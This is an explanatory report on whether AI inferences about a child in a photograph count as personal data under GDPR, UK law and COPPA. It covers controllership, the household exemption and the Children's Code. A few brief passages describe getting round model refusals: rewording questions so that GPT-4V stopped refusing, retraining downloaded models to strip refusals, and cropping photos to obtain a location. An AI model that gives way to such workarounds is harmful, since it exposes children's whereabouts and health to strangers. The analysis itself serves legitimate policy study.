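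Without a stored record, there is nothing to copy, correct or erase, and the next person to upload the photograph may get the same guess. The right to object applies to future processing, but to honour an objection from the girl's parents, the company would have to recognise her in pictures that strangers upload later. That would mean keeping a template of her face and comparing it with every child's photograph it receives, which is far more intrusive than the guess they objected to. Blocking her name would be easier, but it wouldn't prevent guesses from a photograph uploaded without her name.

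The parents can still complain to the regulator or claim compensation, using a screenshot as evidence. For compensation, they would have to prove actual damage, although the Court accepts that distress or a well-founded fear of misuse can count.

Unstored answers are less common than this suggests, because hosted chatbots usually save conversations in the account of the person who asked. The girl's data are then in her uncle's chat history. Her parents can request them, but the company may be unable to find the data without his account details, and the GDPR doesn't require it to collect extra information just to identify the people its data are about. The company must also protect the uncle's privacy when it replies. The quickest remedy is to ask him to delete the chat.

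### Does the model itself contain the child's data?

If a trained model's weights are personal data, the girl's parents could in principle demand changes to the model, and anyone who downloads it would hold her data too.

Hamburg's data protection regulator argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model contains no personal data. Training breaks text into fragments, often smaller than words, and adjusts the model's weights to reflect how fragments tend to follow one another. On this view, the weights hold statistical relations among fragments and no record of any individual. The regulator also argued that extracting training text would take disproportionate effort, and that a correct statement about a person doesn't prove the model stored it, because a plausible guess can be right by chance. It concluded that people can exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs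 but not over the model itself, and that unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful to use the finished model.

The EDPB disagreed five months later in Opinion 28/2024, which the Irish regulator had requested. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set from the weights, or that users could obtain such data through their questions, even by accident. Both conditions take account of all the means someone might reasonably use. Regulators should decide case by case and may ask for the developer's documentation and test results. A model designed to produce information about particular people, such as one that imitates a named person's voice, can't be anonymous.

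The Opinion also differs from Hamburg on what happens after unlawful training. If a model still contains personal data, the original breach may make its later use unlawful, and another company that adopts the model should check how the developer made it. Regulators may order a developer to erase the unlawful data or, in serious cases, the model. If the model is anonymous, the breach doesn't make its later use unlawful.

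The disagreement is about whether the weights contain information that nobody can locate in them. Hamburg's account suits the great majority of training text, which leaves only a faint general trace, but it fits poorly with passages that models can repeat word for word. Courts have also disagreed about this problem in copyright cases. In November 2025 the High Court in London found that an image generator's weights stored no copies of the photographs used to train it. A week later a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models did contain song lyrics they could reproduce. The two cases involved different models and evidence, which somewhat supports the EDPB's case-by-case approach.

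Both positions miss something about inference. The Opinion's test concerns people whose data were in the training set. If a developer trains on a school newsletter that lists prize-winners, and the model later recites a girl's name and class, it has memorised a fact about her and the Opinion applies. But a model that has never encountered the girl at the gate could still recognise her school from its crest, because it learned a fact about the school in training. Its knowledge that an inhaler suggests asthma, or that Year 6 pupils are 10 or 11, is not about any identifiable person either.

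A model could pass the anonymity test and still infer a child's school, age and health from a stranger's photograph. The usual ways of reducing memorisation, such as removing duplicates and filtering out names, do not affect that ability. Treating the model's weights as personal data protects children in the training set, but not other children it makes inferences about later.

### The EU's plan to change the definition

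In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its "digital omnibus", a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The draft extended the reasoning of *EDPS v SRB*. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not itself reasonably identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have weakened the argument from the vehicle-number case, since the uncle's ability to identify his niece would not by itself have made the information personal data for the chatbot company.

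The member states rejected the proposed change to the definition of personal data. IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* (2026), from a privacy professionals' association, describes a February draft that removed it. In the spring, a note from the Council of the EU, where the governments negotiate, recorded that a majority of delegations supported the deletion. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the EDPB and the EDPS had also objected, and the head of the EDPS warned that the proposal "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data". On 21 October 2026 the Council announced an agreed position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position keeps the present definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation, the replacement of names with codes, according to The Brussels Times'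 *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

Part of the Commission's idea may survive in recitals, which guide judges but don't bind them. A March working paper, the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), contained a recital stating that information is not personal data for an entity without reasonable means of identifying the person. In June, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published by Truth on the Market, a blog that had wanted the new definition, complained that the remaining reforms had mostly moved into recitals and EDPB guidance.

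A different clause now matters more to AI developers. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) explains that the Council's text would let companies rely on legitimate interests to train AI, while people would keep a right to object. White adds that it would also allow some use of sensitive data for training, with safeguards. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian campaign group noyb argues that companies' interests would now generally prevail, even over those of people who have never used an AI product, and that the promised safeguards only repeat existing duties. noyb campaigns on this issue and gives the clause its broadest reading. The Commission's original version kept the balancing test and its special mention of children. If that survives, a developer would still have to justify training on the girl's photograph, but would start from a stronger position than today.

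None of this is law yet. Parliament must agree its position before negotiations with the Council can start, and Rudl gives February as the expected date. That may slip, since *Digital Omnibus*, from the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split in the largest group has paused Parliament's talks. The UK is outside this process. A previous government's bill would have narrowed the UK definition, but it lapsed with the 2024 election, and the 2025 Act did not change the definition.

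### The four cases under UK and EU law

| Case | Is the inference about the girl personal data? | What can her parents do in practice? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. She uploads the photograph to a hosted chatbot | Yes | See, correct and erase whatever the company saved in her account |
| 2. Her uncle uploads it | Very probably | Ask him to delete it; complain to the regulator |
| 3. A stranger analyses it with a downloadable model | Yes, in the stranger's hands | Little against the developer, who holds nothing |
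| 4. A developer scrapes it for training | The photograph is; most of what the model learns from it is not | Object to the training, if they know about it |

In the first case, the law covers the inference itself, and so do the practical remedies. The company knows which account the data belong to, so it can't claim not to know whom they concern, even if it has no surname. It may adapt an answer to the child's probable age, but it needs explicit consent to record that she has asthma.

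The US and Europe differ most over the uncle's upload. COPPA gives the company no duties to the girl, but the GDPR requires it to have a lawful ground for producing the same answer and to give her interests the weight due to a child's. In the EU, the company probably can't infer anything about her health without her parents' consent. These rules are hard to enforce because the people with the rights are the least likely to know that the conversation took place.

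When a stranger runs a model on his laptop to guess a girl's school from her picture, the guess is still personal data, because he has the picture. If he is acting as a business, he is a controller and has all the duties of one. If he is a private individual, an exemption for purely personal or household activities may cover him. In that case nobody is accountable to her for the inference, even though it is personal data about a child.

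A developer that scrapes a child's photograph must show that her interests do not outweigh its reasons for doing so. It will rarely have to write to her parents, since the GDPR excuses controllers from individual notices that would take disproportionate effort. Training can also involve direct inferences about her. Developers often use one model to write captions for the pictures that will train another, and a caption such as "girl of about nine with an inhaler" is a new statement about a child, stored next to her photograph. That caption is much easier to find and erase than anything in the model's weights. If the trained model uses what it learned from her picture to guess another child's age, the guess is the other child's personal data, and the first child's parents have no claim over it.

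## Who answers for an inference when the developer never deals with the child?

Even when an inference about a child is personal data, the child's parents may have nobody to hold responsible for it. COPPA and data protection law both assign duties to particular roles, and several companies may have contributed to the same inference.

Suppose the girl's uncle keeps his pictures in a photo-album app. The app's maker pays to use a large developer's hosted model, which labels every picture so that customers can search their albums. When he adds the photograph from the school gate, the model labels it "girl, about nine, school uniform, probably has asthma", and the app saves the label. The developer trained the model, the app's maker chose what to use it for, and the uncle supplied the picture. The label describes only the girl, who took no part in making it.

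The developer, the company that built the app, and the uncle each know only part of what matters. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), developers know how their models tend to fail but not how people will use them, while the companies that build products on the models know how they are used but are often smaller and less technically capable. In this case, the developer may have measured how often its model misjudges children's ages without knowing that anyone stores the results. The uncle knows who the girl is but may not realise that the app is guessing about her.

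### Operators and service providers under COPPA

COPPA gives none of them a duty to the girl, because an adult uploaded the picture. FTC staff confirm this for general-audience services in *A Guide for Business and Parents and Small Entity Compliance Guide*, which does not bind the Commission.

The roles matter under COPPA when a child uploads the picture. If the same developer also supplies a drawing app for young children and the girl adds her photograph there, the app maker can be an operator even if it collects nothing itself. The Rule also covers a service "on whose behalf" somebody else collects or keeps its users' information. Collection is on the app maker's behalf if its agent or service provider does the collecting, or if the app maker benefits from letting someone else collect information directly from its users.

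The FTC added the wording about benefit in 2013. Until then it had made the company that gathered the information solely responsible for notice and consent. App makers objected that they often had no access to what other companies' components collected, and that small firms could not afford the responsibility. The FTC replied that Congress had not intended a "loophole" that left nobody responsible. It made the provider of a children's service strictly liable, so the provider answers for the collection even if it took care and knew nothing about it. The FTC also refused to exempt companies that had checked their suppliers, although it considers such checks when deciding whether to bring a case. It reasoned that the app maker knows which components it has built in, whereas a parent can't be expected to trace them. The FTC did not change this definition in its 2025 amendments.

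So the maker of the drawing app can't defend itself by saying that only the model developer collects information. The developer is less exposed to liability, because the FTC treats a component supplier, such as the model developer, as jointly responsible only if it actually knows that it is collecting information directly from users of a children's service. The FTC expects that in most cases a supplier will know this because the app maker says so or because someone at the supplier notices. FTC staff add that a list of children's sites from an advocacy group probably isn't enough to establish actual knowledge, though screenshots might be. A supplier in doubt may ordinarily rely on the app maker's specific assurance that its product isn't for children, but not on the app maker's acceptance of standard terms that forbid children's products.

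If the girl's picture passes through the app maker's servers, the developer can also argue that it collected nothing "directly" from her. If the developer uses the picture only to support the app's operation, it is a service provider, and the app maker owes the duties to her parents. Any other use, such as training, makes the developer a third party and requires separate parental consent.

The FTC has pursued one company in roughly the developer's position, InMobi, an advertising network that worked inside other companies' apps. It alleged that COPPA applied because InMobi collected wireless network identifiers to infer a child's precise location. This case supports limits on inference more strongly than most of the platform cases do. But the COPPA Rule's list of personal information includes street-level location and not illness, so the FTC would find it harder to bring the same case over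 the asthma label.

### Controllers, processors and joint controllers

UK and EU law distinguishes controllers, which decide why and how to process personal data, from processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf and only on its instructions. A processor can still settle practical matters, such as which hardware to use. Companies that decide together why and how to process the data are joint controllers. They must agree which of them does what, and their shares of the responsibility need not be equal. A company's role depends on the facts, even if its contract assigns it a different one.

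The album company is a controller because it decided to label its customers' pictures. The developer would usually prefer to be its processor, but in August 2024 the ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* cast doubt on that role for closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. The developer has already chosen the training data, design and safeguards, which largely determine how the model will treat a picture of a child. A customer that cannot inspect or change those choices has little control over how the pictures are processed. The ICO therefore thought joint control more likely, and its worked examples give the developer different roles for different activities.

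| What the developer does | Its likely role in the ICO's view |
|---|---|
| Collects pictures from the web and trains the model | Controller |
| Labels the album's pictures on its own servers | Processor if the album company has real influence over the processing; otherwise joint controller |
| Adjusts the model with the album's pictures, for the album company | Processor or joint controller, on the same test |
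| Keeps those pictures to train its next general model | Separate controller; a developer that was only a processor first needs the album company's agreement |
| Sells the album company a copy of the model to run itself | Possibly a controller, if the weights contain personal data |

The ICO received 16 responses, with technology companies the largest group. Developers accepted that they were controllers for training, but most of the industry argued that they were processors, or sometimes separate controllers, once a customer put the model to use. One trade body warned that in a joint arrangement the stronger party could push its obligations onto the weaker one, and that people asking for their data might wait longer for an answer. CIPL (2024), an industry-backed policy centre, objected to presuming joint control for closed models or separate control for open ones. The ICO kept its position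 in *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* (December 2024). It also rejected the argument that, because the customer benefits too, a developer remains a processor when it uses the customer's data to improve its own models.

If the developer and the album company are joint controllers, the girl's parents can exercise her rights against either. If the developer is only a processor, they have to start with the album company, which they may never have heard of. The ICO set out its thinking in a consultation, however, and a tribunal might be more willing than the ICO to accept that a paying customer gives the instructions.

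Neither company can use its terms of use to shift responsibility to the uncle. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT, quoted in Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges*, wrote that controllers "should not transfer the risks of the enterprise to data subjects". It added that a company offering such a service to the public should expect people to enter personal data sooner or later. A rule against uploading pictures of other people's children would not excuse a company that knows its customers routinely upload them.

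### The household exemption

The uncle himself probably has no duties. The UK GDPR's *Chapter I General provisions*, like the EU version, exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity". Without this exemption, anyone with an address book or a family album would be a controller who owed privacy notices to their relatives. It doesn't matter that the girl never agreed to be in the album, since most people never agreed to be in address books either.

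According to the Data Protection Commission's *What is the household exemption?*, a person loses the exemption by using the data in a professional or commercial activity or by making it public. If the uncle posts the picture and its label on an open web page, he becomes a controller, but he does not become one by sharing them with the family. The data protection blog Information Rights and Wrongs describes a 2026 High Court judgment holding that posts to a private club's WhatsApp group and Facebook feed fell within the exemption, while other processing in the same dispute did not.

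The household exemption covers the uncle but not the companies he uses. According to the explanatory text in gdpr-info.eu's *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, the GDPR still applies to controllers or processors which "provide the means" for household processing. The album company and the developer must therefore justify the asthma label, even though the uncle who prompted it need not.

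With a downloadable model, there may be no company responsible for the inference. A stranger who saves a girl's photograph and asks a model on his laptop where she goes to school is the only person processing her data. If he does it out of curiosity and tells nobody, he can claim the exemption for household activity. A court might refuse it to a man who was trying to find her, since tracking down somebody else's child is not a household activity. But the ICO would have to learn about it first, and it is reluctant to pursue such cases. In a document on complaints about household activity, it describes itself as "not in the business of policing personal relationships or private behaviour". If he followed the girl, the criminal law on stalking might apply, but it would punish him for following her, not for inferring where she goes to school.

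### Whether supplying the means is enough

Campaigners could argue that the developer is partly responsible for the stranger's guess, since the stranger couldn't have made it without the model. Their best recent authority is the EU Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025). In 2018 an unknown person placed an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace, falsely stating that a woman offered sexual services and including her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller of the data in the advertisement, because the advertisement reached the public only through its marketplace. Russmedia must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them, and refuse them unless the advertiser is the person concerned, has that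 person's explicit consent or can rely on another exception.

Russmedia had not written the advertisement or known what it contained. The law firm Reed Smith notes that, on the Court's reasoning, joint controllers need not all have access to the data, and a platform can share control because it "sets the parameters" of the processing. A model developer also sets parameters, namely those of the model. The Court had gone almost as far in a 2018 case about the Jehovah's Witnesses, when it held that the community could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching from door to door, even if it never saw them, because it organised and encouraged the preaching.

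There are two good reasons to doubt that this reasoning extends to a published model. First, Russmedia ran the marketplace when the advertisement appeared, and, as a commentary on eh.at points out, its terms reserved rights to use customers' content for its commercial purposes. A developer that has published its weights takes no part in the stranger's question and gains nothing from his picture. Second, the Court has divided responsibility by stages. It held the online clothing shop Fashion ID, which had put Facebook's "Like" button on its pages, jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards.

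The GDPR's own text also favours the developer. Recital 18 applies the regulation to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities, but it doesn't make everyone who provides those means a controller. Recital 78 states only that companies that merely make products should be "encouraged" to take data protection into account, so legislators considered manufacturers without giving them a direct duty.

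Russmedia is more relevant to the album company, which receives the picture. The Court tied the duty to check for consent to the act of publishing, so it wouldn't automatically cover a label that only the uncle sees. If the album had a public gallery, the company would be much closer to Russmedia's position. It would have to find the pictures that reveal somebody's health, which it could hardly do without inferring health from pictures of everyone.

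### What a developer keeps and loses when it publishes a model

Before publishing a model, the developer decides what goes into the training data and which requests the model should refuse. The developer also writes the documentation and the licence, which can forbid people to use the model to identify or track others. Once the model is published, anyone can retrain a copy to remove the refusals, and the developer won't learn if someone breaches the licence on a private laptop. The ICO warned in its 2024 consultation that releasing a model openly is irreversible and that others may remove its security measures.

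The ICO expects people who adapt such models on their own computers to be separate controllers in most cases. It also accepts that a developer may play no role in a customer's processing if it only made a product that the customer chose to use. However, its example is a model that the developer may not have trained on personal data, and few general-purpose models are like that. FTC staff similarly say that an app that lets a child decorate a photograph stored on a tablet isn't collecting personal information if it never transmits any. This supports the games industry's view of on-device processing, though the Commission left the question open in 2025. The FTC also excluded app stores from its 2013 definition of an operator if they only offer the public someone else's children's app.

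A developer that collects nothing from children generally doesn't answer for what strangers do with its published model, but it does answer for what it did beforehand. Choosing the training data made it a controller, and *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that the same can be true of researchers who decide independently which datasets to use. If the weights contain personal data, as the EDPB (2024) thinks they can, publishing them is a disclosure, and the ICO expects the developer to have a lawful ground for it. A developer relying on legitimate interests also has to account for its lack of control over later uses. If it can't remove the personal data, the ICO suggests "structured access", such as offering the model only through an interface with safeguards.

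Companies that adopt the model also take on a duty. Mondaq's *Data protection and training AI models* explains that a company using a model that retains personal data must assess whether the developer made the model lawfully, including whether a regulator has found an infringement. The assessment should be more detailed when the use is riskier. An album company could switch to a published model to keep its customers' pictures away from the developer, but it would still have to check where the model came from.

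The EU's AI Act applies to whoever places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether or not they collect data from children. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the provider's duties, which include technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The Act exempts most models released under free and open-source licences from the first two duties, unless they pose a systemic risk. Providers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations have further duties on systemic risk. None of these duties would stop a model from inferring a child's school, but an album company could at least learn from better documentation that the model's age estimates are unreliable for children.

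### Glasses, doorbells and speakers

The uncle at least chose which picture to add. If he wears camera glasses at the school gate and asks them when the next bus leaves, they may send images of every child nearby to a company's servers. The children don't know this, and he may not have noticed most of them.

It is unclear whether the household exemption covers him. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that it did not cover František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath and the house opposite. The ICO follows that ruling for doorbells and domestic cameras that record beyond the owner's property. *ICO guidance on domestic CCTV*, a post on the blog Information Rights and Wrongs, calls the ruling outdated and argues that the exemption depends on the purpose of the processing, not on where a camera points. The blog's reading fits the exemption's wording better.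 On the ICO's reading, a person wearing camera glasses in the street might have to justify filming each passer-by, even when just walking home.

The company behind the glasses is the better target. If it receives the images, it is in the same position as the album company, but with far more children and no customer who can identify them. If the glasses do all the analysis themselves, the company can argue, like the publisher of a downloadable model, that it holds no data. But it usually still controls the software and can update it to change what the glasses will answer. This gives it a larger part in each inference than a developer has after publishing its weights, so the argument for joint control is stronger.

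COPPA may reach further with voice devices in the home than with photographs. FTC staff count smart speakers, voice assistants and connected toys as online services. A child's recorded voice is personal information, and it comes from the child even if an adult bought the device. The operator of a general-purpose speaker can still argue that it lacked actual knowledge, but the maker of a children's toy must get a parent's consent, apart from a narrow exception for spoken requests.

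That consent comes from the family that owns the toy. When a friend visits and talks to it, the toy records another child, and the Rule requires consent from that child's parent. FTC staff also treat what children reveal about their friends as covered information, so a child's remark that a classmate is off school with asthma counts even if the classmate isn't there. The toy's maker could tell the owner's child from visitors by voice, but it would have to keep voiceprints, which are themselves personal information.

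## What would high-privacy defaults and other design-code duties mean for a general-purpose model?

The maker of a talking toy has to decide how the toy treats visiting children it knows nothing about, because it can't cover them by collecting more consents. The UK Children's Code is mostly about design decisions of this kind, but the ICO issued it in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT was released, with apps, games and social networks in mind. A chatbot company has to work out how the code's 15 standards apply to its product before it can follow them.

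### Which models count as a service

The Code applies to an "information society service" that children in the UK are likely to access. The term means a service normally provided for payment, at a distance, electronically and at the user's request. The payment need not come from the user, so a free chatbot qualifies.

The ICO took "likely" in the Code to mean more probable than not, but its later guidance, *‘Likely to be accessed’ by children*, sets a lower bar. A service is in scope if a "significant number" of children use it, and any number that is more than trivial can be significant. In one of the ICO's invented examples, an adult dating site has two million UK users a month, and market research suggests that over 50,000 of them are 15 to 17. That is about 2.5% of users, enough to bring the site into scope unless it keeps them out with effective age checks. A dating site for the over-50s,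 which finds fewer than 20 under-age visitors a month among 200,000 users, stays out of scope.

The ICO warns against treating these figures as benchmarks, but a general chatbot is clearly not a borderline case. Ofcom found that most of the online children it surveyed had used one. Terms that restrict the service to adults make no difference if children use it anyway, and asking for a date of birth is not enough to show that they can't. A provider that accepts users from 13 cannot argue that the Code doesn't apply, because it protects everyone under 18.

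The Code oddly exempts "preventive or counselling services", so a counselling app for teenagers may fall outside it while a general chatbot that receives the same confidences is covered. Data protection law applies to both.

A model is probably not a service once someone has downloaded it, because the developer then provides nothing at a distance and receives no personal data. The ICO excludes electronic toys that never connect to the internet for the same reason, since their makers cannot access what the toys store. A stranger who runs the model on his laptop therefore meets no privacy settings, only any refusals the developer trained into the model, which he can remove. The download page may be a service, but few children would visit it, and it handles little more than the downloader's account details. The Code applies again if a company hosts the downloaded model as a chatbot that children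 use.

### Settings that carry over

The ICO doesn't require a provider to offer a privacy setting for data its core service can't work without. Any other use of data needs its own setting, which stays off until the child turns it on. In a music service, for example, finding a track, recommending others and showing friends what someone is listening to are separate elements.

A chatbot's core service is answering the message a child has just sent, using the conversation so far. Remembering her in later conversations and training on what she wrote are extras. The ICO lists "improve", "enhance" and "personalise" among the purposes that go beyond the core, which weakens the argument that training is core because it keeps the service good. It also says it will look very carefully at companies that stretch the definition of a core service.

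| Feature of a chatbot | Setting on a child's account | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Off | Default settings |
| Memory and personalised answers | Off, with a separate switch for each use | Profiling |
| The device's location | Off, with a visible sign whenever it is on | Geolocation |
| Public links to chats, and connections to other companies' apps | Off | Data sharing |
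| Stored chats and uploads | Deleted after a short, stated period | Data minimisation |
| Requests to change a setting | Neutral wording and equally prominent buttons | Nudge techniques |
| A parent's view of the account | A sign that tells the child when a parent is monitoring | Parental controls |
| Seeing, correcting and deleting data | A prominent button that a child of that age can use | Online tools |

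The ICO says a provider may keep data for as long as the part of the service the child is using needs it, but doesn't say how many days count as a short retention period. Models already misjudge children's ages from their speech and writing, and keeping chats out of training may make this harder to fix because developers would have less material from children.

A chatbot's memory raises the hardest questions. If a chatbot saves notes on a child's moods or interests, the company is profiling her, and the ICO considers "providing a personalised service" too vague a purpose. The company would need separate switches for remembering her hobbies, adjusting the tone of answers and suggesting things to buy. Profiling may be on by default if there is a compelling reason, such as recognising that a disabled child needs subtitles. A chatbot could use this exception to remember that a child relies on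 a screen reader, but the note would reveal a disability, so the company would still need a legal ground for holding health data.

If a company can't protect children from the harmful effects of profiling, it has to remove their option to turn profiling on. The ICO also holds a provider more responsible for what it recommends on the basis of a child's data than for what the child searches for. An ordinary chatbot answer resembles a search result, but an answer shaped by six months of notes about a teenager's low moods is closer to a recommendation.

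The standard on nudging is easier to apply to screens than to conversation. The ICO illustrates it with a large green "yes" button beside a "no" in small print, but a chatbot can also nudge through what it says. If the model asks a nine-year-old for her name and school to seem friendly, it leads her to give away data it doesn't need, which the standard forbids. The company could instruct the model to ask children for personal details only when it needs them to answer.

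### Explanations, promises and assessments

The transparency standard calls for short, age-appropriate explanations at the moment a company starts using a child's data. For children of six to nine, the ICO suggests cartoons, video or audio, with advice to leave a protective setting unchanged or get a parent. When a child chooses a photo to upload, a short clip could explain that the chatbot may be able to work out where it was taken. The clip would be easy to add and wouldn't require changing the model.

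Another standard requires providers to keep the promises they publish. This could matter a good deal for refusals, because if a company announces that its chatbot won't infer personal details from photographs, children and parents can expect it not to. Yet GPT-4V refused almost no requests once Tömekçe and colleagues had reworded their questions. A provider whose product departs from its policy in this way risks a finding that it collected children's pictures unfairly, though unfortunately the easiest way to avoid that finding is to promise less.

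Before launch, the provider must carry out an impact assessment. The ICO's list of what the assessment should describe includes profiling, location, special category data and "any processing of inferred data". The designers of a video feed know what they built it to predict, but nobody has a list of what a general-purpose model will infer, because its users decide what to ask. The provider would have to find out by testing. It could give the model staged pictures like those children upload, ask for the child's age, school and illnesses, and record how often the model answers and how often it is right.

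The provider must assess the service again after a significant change, and replacing the model should count as one. A new version may refuse quite different questions, as happened when OpenAI updated its audio model. If the assessment finds a high risk that the provider can't reduce, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Larger providers should normally consult children and parents too.

Under the standard on connected toys, a device should show a light or similar sign when it is recording, and should not collect personal data while it is only listening for its name. A toy company that buys the online part, such as a model, from another company remains responsible for it. Two other standards affect how a provider applies all the rest. The provider must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, and the ICO thinks a company's commercial interests are unlikely to outweigh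 a child's privacy. It must also either establish which users are children or give all users a child's protections.

### When the risk lies in the answer

Suppose the girl uploads her school-gate photograph with training, memory and location all switched off, and asks the chatbot to turn it into a birthday invitation. The model reads the crest and adds the school's name. She sends the invitation to someone she knows only from an online game, who now knows where to find her on weekdays even though every setting was correct.

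Switching location off wouldn't have prevented this, because the ICO defines geolocation data as data taken from a user's device that indicates where the device is. Coordinates stored in an image file probably fit that definition, and a chatbot could remove them on upload, but the crest and the bus stop don't fit it easily. A lawyer might argue that a picture just taken on a phone also shows where the phone is, but that argument wouldn't cover last year's picture or a typed message. The ICO's reasons for the standard, which include the risk of abduction, apply equally to a location that a model infers.

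Data minimisation has a similar gap if it only limits what a company collects, because the company needed the whole photograph, including the inhaler, to make the invitation. But the underlying GDPR rule limits the personal data a company processes to what the purpose requires. The school's name is personal data that the model produced itself, and the invitation didn't need it. On that reading, a chatbot should say and save nothing about a child beyond what the request calls for. This is probably the Code's most useful protection against unwanted inference, and it requires no new wording.

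The standard on detrimental use is less helpful than its name suggests. It forbids uses of children's data that are obviously harmful or go against official advice, and the ICO tells providers to take "particular care when profiling children, including making inferences". But the official advice cited in the standard covers advertising, broadcasting, the press, games and features that keep children on a service, and the ICO notes that it doesn't regulate content. The ICO could use this standard against a companion chatbot that draws on a child's loneliness to keep her talking, though it would find it much harder to act on a single indiscreet answer.

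### A high-privacy default for inference

A company could go further and limit inference by default on children's accounts. Unless the user changed the setting, the model would decline to say where a photo of a child was taken, which school the child attends, who her relatives are or what illness she might have. It would also leave such facts out of other answers and its saved notes. It could still describe the scene, check the spelling on a poster or design an invitation.

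Some children would lose useful help under this default. A boy who found an old holiday photo of himself couldn't ask the model which beach it was. A 15-year-old couldn't send a picture of a rash on her own face and ask what it might be, which may be a question she doesn't want to ask a parent. The losses would be greater if the company couldn't tell who was a child and applied the default to everyone. A grandmother couldn't use the model to sort an album by place. A blind father would get less detailed descriptions of his children's photographs, and investigators who search for abused children by studying the backgrounds of pictures would need special access.

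Refusing to answer health questions would do the most harm, because people usually ask them for good reasons, while refusing to name a child's school would do very little harm. A sensible company would switch off identification and precise location but still answer health questions that the user raises. The ICO wants separate settings for separate purposes anyway.

Users could also easily get around such a default. A model needs only the background to locate a photo, so a user can crop out the girl and ask about the gate. To prevent this, the company would have to refuse to locate ordinary street scenes, which many more people have an innocent reason to ask about.

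The text of the Code supports part of this design. Unless the child changes a setting, the provider may use her data only as far as the service requires, and the Code covers data the provider infers. Inferences that nobody asked for, or that the provider saves for later, should therefore be off by default. It is less clear what the Code requires if the girl asks where her own picture was taken. Locating it is then the service she requested, and the ICO sees no point in offering a privacy setting when switching off the data use would leave no service. But a chatbot can still work without locating photographs, and the ICO says providers should interpret the core service narrowly. The argument for keeping location inference off by default therefore seems stronger, but none of the ICO's fines so far has depended on it.

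### A child without an account

Each of these settings applies to one account. The girl may have an account with every protection on, but those protections don't cover the photograph her uncle uploads from his. Even if the company gave all its users a child's settings, as the ICO allows, her uncle could still change his.

The wording of other standards isn't limited to the user's own data. Under the data-sharing standard, providers should not disclose "children's data" without a compelling reason. The ICO counts making a child's data visible to a third party as sharing, and specifically mentions inferred data. When a chatbot infers which school the girl attends and tells the uncle, it is sharing her data in this sense. Read literally, the Code forbids that unless the company has a compelling reason.

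Applying the standard this way would be a stretch, because the ICO wrote the Code for services that children use, and its risk assessments and examples concern the children who use them. The literal reading would also be strange, since the same answer about the same girl would break the Code on a chatbot that children use but not on a business tool that they don't. The GDPR's general rules on fairness and legitimate interests apply to both, so they are a better basis for her parents' complaint. The closest the Code comes to protecting a child without an account is its standard on connected devices, which expects the default service to suit any child who visits, but only covers children who use the device.

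The design duty that Parliament added in 2025 may protect some children who are not users of a service. Baroness Beeban Kidron, who founded the British children's rights charity 5Rights, secured the amendment, according to the charity's *New UK data law*. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a provider must consider two "children's higher protection matters". The first is how to protect and support children "when using the services", which leaves out the girl in her uncle's picture. The second is that children merit specific protection for their personal data and have different needs at different ages, and its wording is not restricted to users. But the duty applies only to services that children are likely to access, and the Act says it implies nothing about what other controllers should consider.

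ICO's *What should our general approach be to handling children’s personal information?* confirms this limit, though the ICO thinks other organisations that regularly handle children's data would do well to follow the same approach. The ICO revised this guidance on 15 May 2026 and, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *ICO updates guidance on using children's information*, organisations should now avoid profiling children "wherever possible". That advice applies regardless of who holds the account, but it is guidance on the GDPR and not one of the Code's standards.

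### An audit of AI tools in schools

MediaLaws' *(Un)fairness by design*, by Ayça Atabey, Kim Ringmar Sylwander and Sonia Livingstone, assesses five AI tools that children use for learning against the 15 standards of the Code as it stands. The researchers chose Character.AI, Grammarly, MagicSchool.AI, Microsoft Copilot and Mind's Eye after consulting young people, teachers, developers and others. They walked through each product as a user would, compared its marketing with its terms and privacy policy, and used the browser tool Ghostery to see which trackers it loaded.

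None of the five fully conformed. Some tools that advertised their privacy used advertising or analytics cookies, or had consent screens that steered users towards accepting them. Privacy was not high by default, profiling and commercial tracking were not limited, and children often had no accessible way to exercise their rights. Even tools built for accessibility often lacked a privacy notice that a child could follow.

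High-privacy defaults may protect children less at school, where a pupil usually doesn't choose the tool and the school or its software supplier may have fixed the settings before she logs in. She also can't realistically refuse to use a tool her teacher has set for homework. A setting that is off by default protects her only if the school can't turn it on for her.

The researchers describe the audit's scores as work in progress. They worked from outside the companies, so they often lacked the public information to judge matters such as impact assessments. Atabey and Livingstone also contributed to 5Rights' own code for AI, so they are not neutral about what good design looks like. The published findings cover cookies, defaults and notices, and don't measure what the tools can infer about pupils. Still, the tools fell short even on the standards that need no reinterpretation for AI. In *The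 Age Appropriate Design Code can protect children from AI harms*, the charity 5Rights argues that the existing Code would provide much of the protection children need if the ICO enforced all 15 standards. It notes that the ICO has not confirmed any service as fully compliant.

### Codes written with AI in mind

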